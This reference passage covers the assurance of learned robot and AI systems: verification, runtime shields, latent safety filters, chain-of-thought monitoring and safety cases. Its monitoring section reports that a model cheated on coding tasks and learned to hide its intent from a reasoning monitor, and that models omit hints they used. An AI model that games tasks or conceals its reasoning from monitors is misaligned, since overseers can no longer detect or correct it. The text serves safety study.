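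The competition's language problems avoid this difficulty because they involve verifying only a small filter. A language model converts a sentence and its paraphrases into lists of numbers. A classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorts these lists, for example to recognise people asking whether they are talking to a machine. The verifier checks that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box around the paraphrases' lists. It proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the rest. Engineers could put such a filter in front of a chatbot, but the proof would not cover the chatbot or the language model that converts the sentences.

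### Checking each action before it happens

Engineers can check a large network's actions one at a time instead of verifying the network itself. They can do this with a shield, a program that compares each proposed action with a model of the system and replaces the action if it could lead to harm.

Suppose the robot is driving towards a rack at speed v, with d metres to go, and can lose 2 metres per second of speed every second. It needs v²/4 metres to stop, so the engineers define

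B = d − v²/4

The robot can stop in time as long as B is at least 0. At 1 metre per second and 0.4 metres from the rack, B = 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. Driving on for another 0.2 seconds would shrink the gap to 0.2 metres and B to −0.05, so if the planner proposes this, the shield rejects it and brakes. The robot then stops 0.15 metres from the rack.

Control engineers call a function like B a barrier certificate. To prove that the robot never hits the rack, they must show that B is negative in every collision and that, from every state where B is at least 0, the shield has some action that keeps B at least 0. Full braking is such an action, because the gap and the braking distance then shrink at the same rate. The argument works for any number of steps, so nobody has to simulate the whole journey. However, it depends on how well the brakes work. If a wet floor halved their effect, the robot would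 need 0.5 metres to stop and would hit the rack.

For more complicated systems, engineers can train a network to serve as the certificate and then verify it. The 12 neural certificates in the competition were for control tasks with two to six state variables and known dynamics. α,β-CROWN proved six of them valid and found states in which the other six failed, so a trained certificate provides little assurance until someone has checked it.

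A latent safety filter extends this method to robots that see through a camera, using a learned world model instead of known dynamics. *AnySafe* (2025) describes the usual design. The world model predicts the result of a proposed action, and a value function V estimates the worst safety margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from then on. If V is too low, the filter replaces the proposed action with its best estimate of the safest action.

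*AnySafe* also lets a user forbid a situation while the robot is in use by supplying an image of it. The user does not have to write a formula, but what is forbidden then depends on which images the network treats as similar. An engineer can check whether the robot came within two metres of a person, but it is much less clear how to check whether a scene was too similar to a photograph.

Because the encoder, the predictions and V are all learned, the argument for the rack no longer proves that the robot is safe. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) proposes a way for such a filter to adjust for its prediction errors. After each action, the filter measures its error as the distance between the latent description it predicted and the one it infers from the new image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then searches for the lowest value of V within that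 radius. When recent errors are large, the radius grows and the filter intervenes sooner.

Cao and Bansal tested the filter on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the 1,500 training runs. The car hit an obstacle when it used earlier filters, but steered away in time with the new one. One earlier filter checked for disagreement among several predictors, but their predictions hardly differed in the slippery zone, even though they no longer matched the car's motion. Cao and Bansal also report significantly fewer failures than with earlier filters across their simulated and physical experiments.

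Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. Over a run of T steps, the share of such steps is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ)

where α and α_traj are tolerances that the engineers choose and λ sets how quickly the radius adapts. With α = 0.10, α_traj = 0.05, λ = 0.05 and 1,000 steps, this is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.019 ≈ 0.17. The limit holds with a probability the engineers also choose, such as 95%, provided that the new run resembles the runs used for calibration.

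So the error may exceed the radius on about 170 of 1,000 steps, possibly including those just before a collision. The theorem gives a statistical bound on prediction error, not on the number of collisions. Its condition about similar runs is also hard to meet just after the floor becomes slippery, when the filter is needed most.

Like any guardrail that reads a latent state, such a filter can distinguish only what its encoder keeps, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out. Measuring prediction errors does not reveal what the encoder drops. If it ignores people behind racks, the predicted and inferred descriptions will both leave them out, and the measured error will stay small.

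The same paper compares three ways to use images that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. Engineers can train a classifier on the finished world model's descriptions, include the labels in the world model's own training, or train a separate encoder on the labels alone. The classifier cannot recover information that the world model has discarded. A separate encoder can keep facts that the planner's encoder drops, and engineers can update the planner without changing this encoder. This makes the separate encoder the most attractive option for verification, although it adds another network to check.

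### What people can read

Inspection is the weakest kind of evidence, but for most large networks it is the main supplement to testing. Architectures differ greatly in what people can learn by inspecting them.

A language-model agent usually writes out its reasoning before it acts. "Chain of Thought Monitorability" (Korbak et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this text can be informative. On hard tasks the model needs the text as working memory, and even on easier ones it often writes down what it intends to do. The paper also calls this opportunity to monitor models fragile, because further reinforcement learning could make the text less readable and future models might reason in latent space without words.

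In "Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior" (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions and answers. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it eventually learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

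Models also leave things out of their written reasoning without any such penalty. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. So although a written plan to break a rule is good evidence of a problem, the absence of one is weak evidence of safety. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its own models.

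Anyone can look at a generative world model's forecasts. For this reason, Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, considers these models immediately useful for safety testing. But a planner can produce far more video than people can watch. If a robot compares 800 plans of five seconds each, watching all of them would take more than an hour for a single decision. Engineers would need an automatic detector to find people in the frames, and its errors would affect the safety check.

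Tran notes that people can interpret a JEPA's forecast only when it is attached to a later task, such as picking up an object. She also reports a claim by Nabla, a clinical AI company that works with AMI Labs, that such systems reason over an explicit, traceable internal state and so leave a clear audit trail. A hospital could store and replay every latent description, but a regulator asking why the system had ignored a patient's falling blood pressure would find only lists of numbers unless someone had also built and tested a way to translate them.

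Decoders are the most common way to translate a model's internal predictions into a form people can inspect. Meta trained one for V-JEPA 2-AC, and the decoded predictions showed a cup moving with a closed gripper and staying in place when the gripper was open. This suggests the model had learned something about grasping.

A decoder may leave out something that the latent description contains, or add something that the description lacks. If most of its training images show an empty aisle, it may draw clear floor wherever the description contains no information. Engineers could test for this with pairs of images that differ only in whether a person is present. They should repeat the test on predicted descriptions, because a decoder that works on descriptions of real images may fail on the tenth step of a rollout.

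A forecast doesn't need to be a realistic picture to be readable. Wang and colleagues describe self-driving car models that predict which cells of a three-dimensional grid will be occupied. Engineers can calculate distances directly from the grid, but it may omit a rare or hidden object.

### Six questions for any design

The six questions below are this reference's synthesis of the evidence, not an established standard. They apply to whichever component the safety argument relies on, such as a policy, a world model or a filter.

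1. Can engineers state the requirement in the component's own variables? "Stay two metres away from people" requires a variable for the distance to the nearest person. ACAS Xu has a comparable variable for aircraft, while a camera image or a latent description does not.
2. Can they test the component alone? If one set of weights produces both forecasts and actions, engineers can measure the forecasts but cannot be sure that the actions depend on them.
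3. Can they bound its error against reality? The units matter here. If a forecast of someone's position is never off by more than 30 cm, the engineers can add 30 cm to the braking distance. They cannot do this with an error of 0.3 in latent space.
4. Does the method scale to the component's real size and inputs? A proof for a simplified version does not cover the version in the robot.
5. Does the result survive further learning and stored memory? After an update, the engineers have to repeat their 3,000 encounters or show that the update cannot matter. Memory multiplies the cases. With ten yes-or-no notes, such as whether an aisle is closed, a robot can be in 1,024 memory states, so 3,000 encounters would cover each state about three times.
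6. Does it hold when a planner optimises against it? Within its assumptions, a proof leaves no exceptions for a planner to find. An error rate measured on random plans does not carry over to the plans a planner selects, so the engineers have to test the selected ones.

The table lists answers to the questions for the five designs, with the warehouse robot as the example. The answers describe typical systems, so a particular robot could do better or worse.

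| Question | Language-model agent | Model-free agent | Generative world model | JEPA with planning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirement in its own variables? | In words; exactly only for commands, such as a speed setting | For speed, but not for distance to people in an image | Only after a detector finds people in the frames | Only through a learned translation of latent numbers | Yes, distance and speed are named quantities |
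| 2. Tested alone? | As a whole; a forecast in words may not explain its choice | As a whole; it makes no forecast to test | Yes, by comparing predicted frames with recordings | Yes, but the error is in latent units | Yes, part by part |
| 3. Error bounded against reality? | Only as a failure rate on sampled tasks | Only as a collision rate on sampled crossings | Statistically, if a detector converts frames into distances | Statistically, but not for anything the encoder leaves out | For brakes, by measurement; for people, partly by assumption |
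| 4. Scales? | Sampling does; proof does not | Proof works for small networks with few inputs, not for broad changes in a camera scene | Sampling does, slowly; proof of whole videos does not | Sampling does, quickly; proof of whole rollouts does not | Proof works for the written rules; perception needs sampling |
| 5. Survives learning and memory? | No, training, notes or earlier text can change its behaviour | Only with fixed weights and memory states that the tests covered | Only with fixed weights; earlier frames add cases | Only with fixed weights; otherwise the numbers may change meaning | The rules do; new parameters and perception need new checks |
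| 6. Holds under optimisation? | Not if it searches for plans that a checker misjudges | No planner in operation, but training may have exploited a simulator's faults | Doubtful, since search favours videos that wrongly look safe | Doubtful, since search favours latent errors that look safe | For proven limits, as long as the assumptions hold |

A separate world model helps most with the second and third questions. Without moving the robot, the engineers can replay a month of recorded crossings, compare each forecast with what happened next, and find the conditions in which the model does badly. They cannot do this with a model-free policy, because it produces no forecast. The audit of single transitions by Lu and colleagues is a partial substitute, but engineers must already know the true probability to use it.

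Readable variables help with the first question, and designers can choose them with or without a separate world model. ACAS Xu has the variables its requirements need, although it has no separate world model. A JEPA with planning does have one but lacks a variable for the distance to a person, so separation does not settle the question.

Planning can make a proof harder to scale. To verify a ten-step rollout, the engineers have to treat the world model as a network ten times as deep, then account for the planner that chooses between rollouts. With a direct policy of the same size, they only have to analyze one pass per decision, but a proof about a whole crossing would still require a model of the aisle.

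A separate world model also doesn't by itself keep a verification result valid after an update. Adding a planner makes the sixth question harder to answer, but engineers can reduce this problem by keeping the checker separate from the planner's model, with its own sensors and training data.

The hybrid does best in the table, mainly because people wrote part of it by hand. But the engineers don't have to build the whole robot that way. They could add a distance sensor and a short braking rule to any of the five designs and prove one important property of that rule, whatever the rest of the robot does. This is a small version of the guaranteed safe AI approach, and it works only for harms that a sensor can measure.

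### What a safety case adds

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power already combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. The argument starts with an overall claim, for example that the robot will not injure anyone in this aisle, and divides it into smaller claims about the sensors, the brakes, the software and the people. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as a proof for the braking rule, a statistical bound for the detector and a bench test for the brakes.

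The University of York has adapted this practice to machine learning. "Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems" (2021), by Richard Hawkins and colleagues, sets out six stages. Engineers first decide what the learned component contributes to the safety of the whole system, then justify its requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The six questions above fall mostly under requirements and verification. A safety case must also establish whether the training data included enough people pushing trolleys and who must approve an update.

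In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a post for York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, Zou (2026) explains why accurate prediction is not enough for safety assurance. A prediction is an estimate of what is likely to happen, while assurance requires justified confidence that the system will stay within acceptable limits even when conditions change. World models typically contain no explicit record of their operating assumptions, their limits or what counts as acceptable behaviour, so engineers have to record these elsewhere.

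Zou uses poor visibility as an example. A model may have learned that collisions are more common in fog, but a safety case also has to establish what happens to this vehicle's stopping distance and sensors when visibility drops, and at what point it must slow down or stop. These are questions about cause and effect, and a correlation in the training data may not be enough to answer them. Zou proposes a "structural causal world model", intended to represent such relationships explicitly from design through to operation.

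Zou also warns that the perception system, the planner, the simulator, the runtime monitor and the safety case may each contain different assumptions. In the warehouse, the braking rule might be designed for people moving at up to 2 metres per second, while everyone in the simulator walks at 1.4. The robot could pass a million simulated crossings without being tested at the speed on which the proof depends. Checking the planner, the simulator or the rule alone would not reveal this mismatch, but an engineer who had to write both figures into the same argument would probably notice it.
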